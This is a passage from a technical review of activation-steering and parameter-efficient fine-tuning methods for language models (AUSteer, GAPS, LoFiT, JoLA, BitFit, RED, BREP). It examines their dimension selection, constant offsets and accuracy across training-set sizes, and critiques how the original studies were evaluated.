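where wᵢ is the i-th column of W. Changing xᵢ changes how much of wᵢ enters the sum. Different columns raise the probability of different output tokens, so steering a whole head or layer pushes toward helpful and harmful tokens at once.

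In one example, the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 70.5% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Steering one head with SADI, an existing method that steers whole heads, raised the score to 73.7%, but steering only dimension 84 of that head raised it to 74.5%. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised it further, and adding two harmful ones to those four lowered it.

The example is less conclusive than it looks. Feng and colleagues seem to have picked the best dimensions using the test set, because they tried every fourth dimension and the unedited model's score matches the one they report for the 3,270 test questions. On a sample question, steering dimension 84 also raised the probability of "yes" and lowered that of "no". About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so making the model answer "yes" more often could raise accuracy without improving its reading of the passage.

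The argument about columns also doesn't show that single dimensions are the right unit, because the same sum can be written along any set of perpendicular axes, and the terms would again have different effects. Single dimensions are easy to select and take little compute to edit, but a helpful direction may be spread over many of them.

### AUSteer's score and edit

AUSteer, the method that Feng and colleagues build on this argument, selects dimensions by counting. It needs contrast pairs, each with a question and a right answer on one side and the same question and a wrong answer on the other. For each dimension, it records whether the activation is higher on the right answer or the wrong one:

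r⁺ = share of pairs where it is higher on the right answer
r⁻ = share of pairs where it is lower on the right answer
score = the larger of r⁺ and r⁻

A score of 0.5 means that the dimension doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means that it always does. Because the score ignores the size of the difference, it is comparable across layers, although activations tend to grow from one layer to the next. AUSteer takes the k dimensions with the highest scores in the whole model, with k at most 100, and rescales them:

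new x = x + γx, with γ = αr⁺ if r⁺ is larger and γ = −αr⁻ otherwise

Here α sets the overall strength. If a dimension is higher on the right answer in 80% of pairs and α is 10, then γ = 8 and the activation becomes nine times as large.

Feng and colleagues say that this rescaling preserves the activation's sign, but it flips the sign for dimensions with a negative γ. Their best values of α range from 8 to 100 and r⁻ is at least 0.5 for these dimensions, so γ is −4 or lower, which is enough to reverse the sign. The rescaling also moves an activation in the intended direction only when the activation is positive. Suppose a dimension is typically −1 on right answers and −2 on wrong ones. Its γ is positive because its activation is higher on right answers, but multiplying −1 by nine gives −9, which is past the value for wrong answers.

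Even so, AUSteer did well in tests. With up to 1,000 contrast pairs per task, the average accuracy over three commonsense and two arithmetic tasks was:

| Model | Unedited | SADI | AUSteer on heads | AUSteer on MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

The best values of k and α varied widely between tasks. When Feng and colleagues chose them for Llama-2 using 100 validation questions instead of their full search, the average fell only from 61.3% to 61.0%.

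They also replaced one part of the method at a time on Gemma-2-9B, editing the MLPs:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.0% |
| Dimensions selected by the size of the activation difference | 83.1% |
| Same strength for all selected dimensions | 83.0% |
| Fixed offset instead of rescaling | 82.1% |
| Random dimensions | 79.1% |
| Unedited model | 78.2% |

With AUSteer, editing random dimensions gained only 0.9 points over the unedited model, while editing the selected ones gained 5.8. With LoFiT, by contrast, editing random heads gave most of the improvement. This is likely because LoFiT trains its edits, so gradient descent can find a useful edit for almost any head. AUSteer only increases or decreases existing activations, so it depends on finding dimensions where that helps.

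Editing more dimensions made AUSteer worse. On COPA, a test of cause and effect with 500 questions, accuracy with Llama-2-7B-Chat was:

| Dimensions edited | 0 | Under 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.8% | 82.8% | 77.2% | 73.2% | 70.8% | 70.4% |

Accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level, but not far below it. Feng and colleagues searched for a good edit strength when they edited all the dimensions. If they did the same here, they probably chose edits too weak to change accuracy much. Turning down the least useful dimensions instead of turning up the most useful ones gave 71.6% accuracy on this task.

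### Gating dimensions while the model runs

AUSteer's selection stays the same for every input. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a second gate that depends on the current activation. The method starts from an ordinary mean-difference steering vector and blocks it in the dimensions where steering seems unnecessary.

The first gate is static. For each dimension, they estimate the probability that a random example of the unwanted behaviour has a higher activation than a random example of the wanted behaviour. A value of 0.5 means that the dimension carries no information about the behaviour. With n examples on each side, the estimate for such a dimension varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

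σ₀ = √((2n + 1)/(12n²))

The gate opens only if the estimate is more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. With 700 examples on each side, σ₀ is 0.0154, so the estimate has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The second gate opens for a dimension only if its current activation is more probable under the unwanted behaviour than under the wanted one. Fereidouni and colleagues estimate these probabilities by fitting a bell curve to the activations from each behaviour. If the curves have the same width and means of 2 (unwanted) and 0 (wanted), the gate opens for activations above 1, and lower activations stay unchanged.

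They tested both gates on toxic text, using Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. They combined them with CAST and DSAS, two existing methods that decide for each token whether or how strongly to apply the whole steering vector. For each version, they chose the steering strength that gave the least toxic text within a limit on side effects. The model could become at most 5% worse at predicting Wikipedia text (measured by perplexity) and put at most 3% less probability on the right answers in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The percentage of toxic continuations was:

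| Model and token-level method | Unedited | No dimension gates | Static gate | Activation gate | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, CAST | 6.52 | 3.70 | 2.78 | 3.06 | 2.14 |
| Gemma-3, DSAS | 6.52 | 3.52 | 2.06 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-3, CAST | 6.42 | 3.56 | 3.20 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Qwen-3, DSAS | 6.42 | 4.06 | 3.18 | 1.86 | 2.32 |

Both gates helped in every row, and the activation gate usually helped more. In a second test, on removing concepts such as "baby" or "football" from the output, the static gate was less dependable. On Gemma-3 with CAST, 64.7% of the original mentions remained with no dimension gates, 69.9% with the static gate alone, and 46.4% with the activation gate alone.

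LinEAS, a 2025 method, selects dimensions during training instead. It learns a scale and an offset for each dimension. An optional penalty on the size of these changes drives many of them to exactly zero. Unlike JoLA's penalty, it also shrinks the remaining changes.

### Selecting directions inside a low-rank edit

Gates can also act on the directions of a low-rank edit. For LoReFT, this would give

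new h = h + Rᵀ(g ⊙ (Wh + b − Rh))

with one gate for each of the r directions. If all the gates are 1, this is ordinary LoReFT. Each closed gate removes a direction and lowers the rank by one, so a penalty on open gates would let training choose the rank. The gates themselves add only r numbers per edit, eight at rank 8.

This avoids the doubt about single dimensions, because the directions in R are learned and need not align with the model's coordinates. In ordinary LoReFT, rotating the rows of R together with W and b doesn't change the edit. It would change the edit if the gates were unequal, so each row of R would then have a separate role.

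The more a surplus direction harms performance, the more removing it can help. In Adila and colleagues' tests of different ranks on WinoGrande, higher ranks did worse in the smallest Qwen3 model, the only one where removing directions could have helped much.

### Less capacity or less damage

Editing only some heads and dimensions might help for either of two reasons. It leaves fewer trainable parameters, which could reduce overfitting on a small training set. Or it could avoid editing parts of the model where changes do more harm than good. The first benefit should shrink as the training set grows, but the second might not.

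The comparison of head selections in LoFiT favours the second explanation. Random heads and LoFiT's heads had the same number of trainable offsets, so a smaller final edit can't explain the six-point advantage on TruthfulQA. Yin and colleagues also ran a test in which the number of parameters did change. RED trains a scaling vector and an offset in every layer, and they compared it with a version that edits only the second half of the layers. With 500 training examples or fewer, average accuracy over four question-answering and arithmetic tasks was:

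| Method | Llama-2 7B | Numbers trained | Llama-2 13B | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 62.4% | 262,000 | 68.7% | 409,000 |
| RED, second half of layers | 58.9% | 131,000 | 66.9% | 204,000 |
| LoFiT, final edit | 60.7% | 12,000 | 69.1% | 20,000 |

Halving RED made it worse on both models, even though the training sets were small. LoFiT beat the halved version with about a tenth as many parameters in its final edit. In these tests, the location of the edits mattered more than the number of parameters.

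GAPS gives the clearest evidence of avoided damage because it trains no edit. Its gates only block parts of an existing vector, which let the method remove more toxic text within the same limit on side effects. AUSteer's results on COPA also fit this explanation, since AUSteer sets its edits by counting rather than by gradient descent.

Edits can also damage a model's performance on other tasks. Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA and then tested it on two sets of trivia questions and MMLU. The unedited model averaged 60.0%, compared with 60.5% for LoFiT, 58.8% for LoRA, 57.9% for RED and 56.9% for ITI. ITI had the lowest average even though, like LoFiT, it edits only selected heads, so limiting an edit to a few heads doesn't guarantee that other abilities are preserved.

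JoLA's gates reduce the number of active parameters and can also prevent edits to heads that are better left unchanged. Both effects may help, but no published test separates them. Researchers could do this by closing the same number of gates at random and retraining the remaining edits.

### When the selection itself overfits

The choice of which heads to edit is also learned from the training data, so it can be poor when the training set is small. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2 13B, editing the heads that had large offsets in a first run gave 40.1%, while editing random heads gave 54.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that scaling vectors are better for selecting heads because they can only amplify or suppress what a head already computes, which leaves less room for overfitting. An offset can add something new, so it may grow large on a head that only happens to help with the training examples.

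Counting methods carry a different risk, because with many candidates, some will look good by luck. The MLPs of Llama-2-7B-Chat have 131,072 dimensions of the kind AUSteer scores. If none of them had anything to do with the task, each would still have a 2 in 1,024 chance of pointing the same way in all of 10 contrast pairs, so about 256 would get a perfect score. AUSteer edits at most 100 dimensions, so every one it edits could be irrelevant to the task.

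Adding pairs quickly makes high scores by luck less likely. With 20 pairs, the expected number of perfect scores by luck is 0.25. The highest score by luck is typically about 0.72 with 100 pairs and 0.57 with 1,000. Dimensions with a strong real signal stand out with far fewer than 1,000 pairs, but weak signals need more. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose with the number of pairs, and 300 to 500 pairs did about as well as 1,000.

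The static gate in GAPS raises its threshold for small samples to help exclude dimensions that separate the two sets only by chance. With 100 examples on each side, a dimension's estimate must be below 0.21 or above 0.79 to pass. With 700, it must be below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 33 or fewer, even a dimension that separates the two sets perfectly cannot pass, because 7σ₀ is more than 0.5. A user with so few examples would have to lower the threshold and accept more false discoveries.

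JoLA has no such threshold, and its stability is harder to judge. Lai and colleagues used the same random seed to draw the 200 training examples in every run, so we can't tell from their results whether a different 200 would open the same gates. Two samples could also lead to different heads but similar accuracy, as LoFiT's results on CLUTRR suggest, so an unstable choice of heads wouldn't necessarily make the method unreliable.

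## Constant offsets: what the bias term contributes and when it does harm

Gates determine where an edit applies. The edit itself usually has two parts, one that varies with the activation and a constant offset that is the same for every token and every prompt. A LoReFT edit, for example, adds

Rᵀ(W − R)h + Rᵀb

to the activation h, and only the second term is constant.

Setting b to zero doesn't always remove an edit's constant effect. Suppose an edit adds Sh + b, and let h̄ be the average activation on a task. Then

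Sh + b = (Sh̄ + b) + S(h − h̄)

The part in brackets is the same for every input, so even without b the edit shifts every activation by Sh̄. LoRA, which has no offset, can therefore act almost like a fixed steering vector. Rescaling can have the same effect. For example, if a dimension averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, multiplying it by 1.1 raises the average by 1 but the standard deviation by only 0.1. Rescaling can't shift the average of a dimension that averages zero.

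### BitFit

Many networks already contain constant terms, because a linear layer computes Wx + b. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, froze every W in the language model BERT and trained only the b's, together with a small classifier on top. In each attention head, for example, they trained the three offsets in

query = W_q x + b_q
key = W_k x + b_k
value = W_v x + b_v

The offsets make up less than 0.1% of BERT's parameters.

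A constant offset can have different effects on different texts, depending on where it is added. A value offset adds the same vector to the head's output for any text, because attention weights sum to 1. A query offset raises the attention paid to some tokens and lowers it for others, depending on their keys. A key offset has no effect, because it changes all of a query's scores by the same amount and the normalisation cancels the change. Consistent with this, the key offsets stayed at their original values during training.

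In BitFit, the offsets that changed most were those of the queries and of the first MLP matrix, whose output goes through a nonlinear function. The effects of both depend on the input. Training only these two kinds of offset gave an average GLUE score of 81.1 with the smaller BERT model, compared with 82.4 for all the offsets, 82.3 for full fine-tuning and 62.1 for the classifier alone. BitFit's success is therefore weak evidence that a constant shift in the residual stream would be enough.

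The choice to train offsets also mattered. Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave 78.5, or 79.5 when they formed whole rows and columns of the weight matrices.

On the larger BERT model, BitFit beat full fine-tuning by 0.3 to 1.4 points on all four GLUE tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, but trailed it by 0.2 to 2.1 points on the four tasks with larger training sets. To separate the effect of training set size from that of task type, Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained the smaller model on subsets of one question-answering dataset, SQuAD. BitFit outperformed full fine-tuning on the small subsets but fell behind on the large ones.

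### RED

Llama models have no offsets in their linear layers, so an operator has to add some. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, introduced RED, which edits the MLP output z in every layer:

new z = s ⊙ z + b

The scaling vector s starts with every entry at 1 and the offset b starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Each layer has 2d trainable numbers, for a total of 262,144 in Llama-2 7B.

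RED came within 0.4 points of LoRA's GLUE average on both RoBERTa models. Its small size seems to limit it more on large training sets. When Wu, Liu and colleagues also edited the queries, keys and values, scores on the two largest tasks rose by 1.1 to 2.0 points, while results on the small tasks were mixed.

### Offsets compared with scaling

Wu, Liu and colleagues also removed one vector at a time from RED and retrained it on three GLUE tasks:

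| Version | MRPC | CoLA | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples (approx.) | 3,700 | 8,600 | 364,000 | |
| Scaling and offset | 90.3 | 68.1 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| Offset only | 89.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| Scaling only | 75.8 | 46.9 | 87.2 | 70.0 |

Removing the offset lowered the average score by 12.4 points, but almost all of that loss came from the two tasks with small training sets. On QQP, scaling alone did nearly as well as the offset alone, possibly because a scaling vector needs more training steps to produce a useful shift, especially in dimensions where the activation is close to zero. The type of task could also explain the difference, since there were only three tasks.

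Lai and colleagues made a similar comparison in JoLA, on attention heads with 200 training examples per task. They found that offsets consistently improved performance more than scaling did. Their explanation is that an offset adjusts the activation directly and keeps the model's existing features, while scaling changes activations "uniformly" and may distort them. That explanation is untested, and "uniformly" is not quite right, because the scaling vector has a separate number for each dimension. A simpler explanation is that an offset can push a head's output in a direction the head isn't currently using, whereas scaling can only multiply what is already there. JoLA's scaling gates also closed more often than its offset gates during training, which fits either explanation.

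### Constant vectors for mathematical reasoning

The strongest evidence for constant offsets comes from Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the residual stream at the end of that layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.0016% of the model's parameters.

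The experiments used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each correct final answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. Training then made solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a mathematics collection, and one pass through it took 314 steps of 128 problems each, or about 40,000 in total.

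The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests, in percent. The last column gives the constant vectors' gain as a share of full fine-tuning's gain.

| Model | Unedited | Constant vectors | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
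| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |

The constant vectors matched full fine-tuning on six of the seven models. Some of the gain must come from learning the answer format, since the unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B scored under 1% on every test. But format is unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 52.2% to 79.9% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

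Other models trained from Qwen2.5-7B have also scored higher than full fine-tuning did in this experiment, which reached 77.3% on MATH500. Open-Reasoner, trained with reinforcement learning, has published scores of 81.4% and 82.2%, and a version trained on a stronger model's solutions reached 88.1%. It is unknown whether constant vectors could match those scores.

Sinii and colleagues suspected that adding the same vector at every token might limit performance. They compared this method with rank-4 LoRA on the last MLP matrix in each layer, which produces a shift that varies between tokens. They trained four models separately on GSM8K (about 9,000 problems) and MATH (about 12,000), and tested each trained model on both. LoRA beat the constant vectors in 13 of the 16 combinations and led by an average of 2.2 points across all 16. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained and tested on GSM8K, the constant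 vectors scored 79.9%, LoRA 85.4% and full fine-tuning 86.5%.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that variation between tokens closes the gap. But LoRA also had about 18 times as many trainable parameters on the Llama models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that variation.

### How offsets might damage arithmetic

Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that scaling models' activations and adding an offset made the models worse at mathematics. They call this edit ReFT, but it is essentially RED applied at the end of each layer and to every generated token. They report that the scaling vectors barely changed during training on 5,000 worked solutions, so they concentrated on the offsets. They propose two causes for the drop in performance.

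The first is a misleading start to the solution. To test this, the edited model wrote the opening tokens of solutions to 100 GSM8K problems, and the unedited model finished each solution ten times. Accuracy was slightly lower than when the unedited model wrote the whole solution, and it fell further as the edited opening grew longer. This is weak evidence for a special problem with openings. If the first few tokens caused most of the harm, short openings should already have lowered accuracy a lot. A longer opening also leaves more room for errors of any kind.

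The second proposed cause is that the offset disturbs the model's representation of numbers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a formula that estimates a number's value from an activation:

P = N · h + c

Here P is the base-2 logarithm of the number, N is a learned direction and c is a constant. The training data consisted of 9,000 addition problems, and the probe's estimates correlated almost perfectly with the true values. If an edit adds α to h, the estimate becomes

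N · (h + α) + c = P + N · α

Because P is a logarithm, raising it by 0.01 makes the estimated number about 0.7% larger, which would turn 5,555 into roughly 5,594.

To see whether such shifts affect answers, Liang and colleagues pushed activations along N while the model added four-digit numbers. A push of length 0.04 caused just over 5 errors in 1,000 sums, and they took this length as the threshold for harm. They then measured how far the trained edit moved activations along N, and found more than 1,000 shifts above the threshold. Movement along N can therefore cause wrong sums, and the edit produces such movement, but the experiment doesn't show that the movement caused the errors in the edited model's solutions.

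### Restraining the offset

Their remedy, called BREP, changes the training data, the tokens that receive the edit and the training loss:

1. Training uses only the first 64 tokens of each worked solution.
2. At run time, the edit applies only to the first 8 generated tokens. The unedited model writes the rest.
3. A controller adjusts the weight w of the training loss according to the average length of the offsets across layers.

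The controller is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering for keeping a quantity near a target. At each training step it computes

e = target length − average offset length
Δw = 0.1e + 0.0001 × (sum of e so far) + 0.01 × (change in e)
new w = w × (1 + 5Δw), with limits of 0.00001 and 0.1
loss = w × next-token loss

If the target is 1 and the offsets start at zero, e starts at 1 and w grows by about half at each step. Once the offsets are well past the target, w falls and training slows. The controller never moves an offset back toward the target, because w stays positive and can't reverse the direction of training.

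The controller may not have fully regulated the length of the offsets. In all five models the average length ended below the target. It was 0.61 against a target of 1 for Llama-3-8B, and 0.14 against 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Under the formulas, w keeps growing while the offsets are short of the target, so unless the lengths overshot earlier, w would have climbed to 0.1 and stayed there. The short offsets in the Qwen3 models may owe more to their learning rate, which was a tenth of that used for the other models.

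The length of the offsets itself seems to matter. On GSM8K, Liang and colleagues found the best accuracy at an average length of about 0.61. The unrestrained offsets had a length of 1.07, and the model using them scored 6.2 points below the unedited model.

The next table gives two scores for each method: the average over three easier tests (GSM8K, SVAMP and MathQA), followed by MATH500.

| Model | Unedited | LoRA | RED | LoReFT | BREP |
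|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 / 40.4 | 75.0 / 39.3 | 71.3 / 41.5 | 68.1 / 37.0 | 75.5 / 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 / 59.8 | 85.2 / 43.7 | 80.5 / 58.1 | 76.7 / 42.6 | 87.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 91.4 / 81.2 | 92.3 / 80.8 | 91.1 / 78.2 | 87.8 / 78.8 | 92.5 / 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8 / 82.0 | 92.7 / 81.8 | 85.7 / 54.2 | 85.4 / 72.4 | 93.0 / 82.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.4 / 84.2 | 93.3 / 84.4 | 90.7 / 63.2 | 86.5 / 73.0 | 93.5 / 84.6 |

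BREP beat RED and LoReFT in every comparison, sometimes by more than 20 points. But its largest gain over the unedited model was 3.7 points, and for the two Qwen3 models it gained less than one point on both measures. Most of its advantage over RED comes from avoiding damage, which makes sense because BREP leaves the model unedited for all but eight tokens of the answer.

Constant offsets can't explain all the damage in this table. LoReFT doesn't modify generated tokens, yet it did worse than RED on the easier tests with every model. LoRA has no offset and lost 16 points on MATH500 with Llama-3.1. These models had already learned to solve mathematics problems, so imitating 5,000 solutions in another style may have made them worse regardless of the method.

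Ablations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct removed one part of BREP at a time:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full BREP | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| Trained on whole solutions | 81.0 | 40.2 |
| Without the controller | 80.0 | 39.4 |
| Edit applied to every generated token | 80.4 | 37.6 |
| Unedited model | 80.0 | 40.4 |

Liang and colleagues write that removing the controller did the most harm, particularly on hard problems. On MATH500, however, editing every token lowered this model's score by 5.1 points, while removing the controller lowered it by 3.3. The difference is only nine questions out of 500. The choice of eight tokens also seems to matter little. On the same model, editing 4 tokens gave 82.3%, 16 gave 81.0% and 32 gave 82.6%.

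A count of errors supports disturbed numbers better than bad openings as an explanation of the harm. Numerical errors (confused data or wrong calculations) fell from 52 with the unrestrained edit to 29 with BREP, while errors of logic or understanding fell only from 62 to 52.

### Why constants helped in one case and hurt in the other

A constant is cheap to learn because every example gives information about the same vector. Suppose a task needs a shift whose size varies linearly with one measurement of the activation. Under the usual assumptions of linear regression, the error variance in an estimated constant is σ²/n for n examples. Estimating how the shift varies as well raises this to

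(σ²/n)(1 + z²)

for an input z standard deviations from the average. At z = 3, the variance is ten times as large. BitFit's results on small subsets of SQuAD fit this reasoning, but having few parameters doesn't guarantee success. With 200 examples, BitFit and RED left Qwen-2.5 at 69% and 72% on commonsense questions in the tests by Lai and colleagues, while the unedited model scored 79%. Like LoFiT's scores in the same tests, those figures average over five settings.

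The drawback of a constant offset is that it also acts where no change is needed. If a fifth of the tokens need a shift of 1 and the rest need none, the constant with the smallest squared error is 0.2, which is too small for the first group and disturbs all the others. A constant that works on one model can also fail on a closely related one. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, added a fixed direction related to reasoning errors such as base-rate neglect. It controlled an instruction-tuned model, but the same procedure worked poorly on a related model trained to reason at length.

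Small disturbances could also build up over a long solution. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of introducing an error, 10 steps would contain at least one error 5% of the time, and 100 steps 39% of the time. Liang and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing edits to eight tokens with edits to all of them, but they didn't measure how the error rate grows with the number of steps. *ReFT* suggests that an edit loses influence over a long answer. This is compatible with errors building up, because LoReFT edits only the prompt, while RED edits every token.

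Sinii and colleagues also applied constant vectors at every token of long solutions, and accuracy rose on all seven models, so constant offsets do not always do harm in this setting. The difference most likely comes from the training. In reinforcement learning, the model works from its own earlier steps, so a vector that corrupts its arithmetic leads to wrong answers and lower rewards. In training on worked solutions, the model always receives the correct earlier steps, so the loss never reflects how one mistake leads to another. But the experiments also differed in their starting models and in the number of problems, 40,000 against 5,000. Training the same offsets on the same problems in both ways would show whether the training method matters.

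## Task accuracy from 100 to 100,000 training examples

Few studies train the same methods on the same labelled task with different numbers of examples. Lai and colleagues cover the widest range in their evaluation of JoLA, the gated edit to attention heads. They compared it with six other methods on 26 tasks, using 200 training examples per task, and then varied the number of examples on two of those tasks, up to 100,000.

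### Twenty-six tasks with 200 examples each

Eight of the tasks are the commonsense tests in Commonsense170K. Another 14 are subject areas of MMLU-Pro, an extension of MMLU with ten options per question. The last four require the model to write text, such as a restaurant description or a very short summary of an article. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One of the competing methods, RePE, computes its edits from contrasting prompts instead of training them.

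The table gives average accuracy in percent for the first two groups and average BLEU for the text-writing tasks:

| Method | Llama: commonsense | Llama: MMLU-Pro | Llama: writing | Qwen: commonsense | Qwen: MMLU-Pro | Qwen: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.7 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 78.7 | 37.2 | 14.0 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 78.3 | 46.2 | 19.5 |
| ReFT | 66.0 | 40.9 | 12.6 | 72.7 | 47.7 | 16.0 |
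| RePE | 63.6 | 35.5 | 8.5 | 69.9 | 29.1 | 12.2 |
| BitFit | 63.1 | 35.0 | 9.3 | 69.2 | 28.7 | 13.5 |
| LoFiT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 11.9 | 69.9 | 43.1 | 12.3 |
| RED | 46.2 | 37.3 | 11.2 | 71.5 | 38.8 | 12.8 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 82.4 | 51.6 | 24.0 |

JoLA had the best average in every column, and it beat LoRA on all 26 tasks with both models. Its small number of trained parameters can't fully explain this, because RED trains almost as many (about 262,000 against 264,000), yet with Llama it scored 24 points lower than JoLA on the commonsense tests and did worse than Llama without fine-tuning.

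With 200 training examples, ReFT, the low-rank edit in this comparison, trailed LoRA in five of the six columns, though only slightly in the three for Llama. The exception is MMLU-Pro with Qwen, where ReFT led by 1.5 points overall and in nine of the 14 subjects. Lai and colleagues overlook this when they write that LoRA outperforms the earlier activation-editing methods "across all tasks". However, ReFT's lead may be due to chance. The subject scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per subject, or 1,400 in total, and an average over that many questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

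Training on 200 examples with most methods lowered Qwen's accuracy on the commonsense tests. LoRA lowered it by 0.4 points overall and ReFT by 6.0. LoRA raised accuracy by ten points on BoolQ but lowered it on five of the other seven tests, including by five points on SIQA, the test about social situations. Qwen already did well on most of these tests, so it had little to learn from 200 examples, and training on them could still make it worse.

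### Learning the task or the answer format

Much of Llama's gain came from learning how to answer. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 43.9% on WinoGrande and 42.0% on BoolQ, below the 50% expected from guessing. With RED, it scored 9.7% on BoolQ, which poor reading comprehension can hardly explain.

The paper's sample answers show the same problem. In one example, the model had to identify which state of matter has a definite shape and volume and reply with the option's number. Llama without fine-tuning repeated all four options, and Llama trained with BitFit repeated two. On a mathematics question, Qwen with ReFT produced exclamation marks and other symbols. Such output is more likely to come from a badly chosen setting than from an edit that is too small.

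Qwen with LoRA, when asked to describe a pub near a certain place, stated the facts correctly and then invented details about the food. JoLA's version stopped after one correct sentence. The reference texts for BLEU are short, so part of JoLA's advantage on the writing tasks may come from its shorter outputs.

Format also affects the comparison across model sizes. Lai and colleagues ran JoLA and LoRA on three more Llama models, again with 200 examples:

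| Model size | SIQA: LoRA | SIQA: JoLA | WinoGrande: LoRA | WinoGrande: JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 31.9% | 37.8% | 29.1% | 49.3% |
| 3 billion | 50.1% | 63.1% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| 8 billion | 63.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 70 billion | 61.8% | 72.2% | 56.5% | 70.3% |

JoLA's largest lead was 20 points, on WinoGrande with the smallest model, but its accuracy there was only at chance. The training apparently taught the model to name one of the two options, but not how to choose between them.

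The leads are also much smaller at 8 billion parameters than at any other size. There is no obvious reason for the method itself to work this way, so a likelier explanation is that LoRA's settings suited the 8-billion-parameter model, which Lai and colleagues used for their main experiments, better than the others. On SIQA, LoRA did slightly worse with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

### One setting against an average of five

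The main weakness of the 200-example study is how it chose settings. Tuning every method on each of 26 tasks would have taken too long, so Lai and colleagues chose five combinations of settings for each competing method and reported the average result. They list the values tried for ReFT, LoFiT, RED, BitFit and RePE, but not for LoRA or JoLA.

LoRA's scores are almost certainly averages over several runs, while JoLA's look like the result of one run with one setting. One of the commonsense tests, OBQA, has 500 questions, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.2%. JoLA's scores of 76.20% with Llama and 86.40% with Qwen are multiples of 0.2%, but LoRA's 73.38% and 82.09% are not.

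A single failed setting can make a good method look poor on average. For example, four runs at 70% and one at 0% average 56%, about what LoFiT scored on the commonsense tests with Llama. One of RED's learning rates was 0.06, 300 times the next highest, so at least one of its runs may well have failed this way.

Averaging over settings measures what a user can expect without tuning. But the comparison would be fair only if JoLA's score were also an average, or if every method used the setting that scored best on validation data.

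LoFiT's results elsewhere suggest that the averages understate its accuracy. Yin and colleagues, who developed LoFiT, found it comparable to LoRA across seven tasks with at most 500 training examples each. In the JoLA study, it was eight to ten points behind LoRA on the commonsense tests. Developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so LoFiT's actual accuracy relative to LoRA may lie between these two results.

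The test of JoLA's gates probably has the same weakness. On a conference poster, Lai and colleagues report that ungated edits to attention heads score 7% on physics and 14.77 and 18.12 BLEU on two writing tasks. LoFiT has the same three scores in the main results. The ungated edits to MLP outputs have the same two BLEU scores as RED, 10.31 and 14.45. If the ungated versions are LoFiT and RED averaged over five settings, the test compares a single setting with an average and overstates what the gates contribute.

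A lucky choice of training examples is less of a concern for JoLA's overall lead over LoRA than for results on a single task. Every method trained on the same 200 examples per task, and the lead held across 26 tasks. On a single task, a different sample could easily change the order of two methods that are a few points apart.

### Accuracy as the training set grows

Lai and colleagues varied the training set on SIQA and WinoGrande, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The original experiment had eight sizes from 100 to 1,000 examples. In slides from July 2025, Lai and colleagues added curves from 1,000 to 100,000 for JoLA and LoRA, and summarised the results as follows:

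| Training examples | Result on SIQA and WinoGrande |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | JoLA clearly ahead of LoRA |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | JoLA about equal to LoRA or slightly better |
| 20,000 to 100,000 | LoRA modestly ahead |

The crossover between JoLA and LoRA therefore falls between 10,000 and 20,000 examples. The simple regression model predicts this pattern for a small edit and a larger one, and LoRA trained about 250 times as many parameters as JoLA here. BitFit showed a similar pattern against full fine-tuning on subsets of SQuAD.

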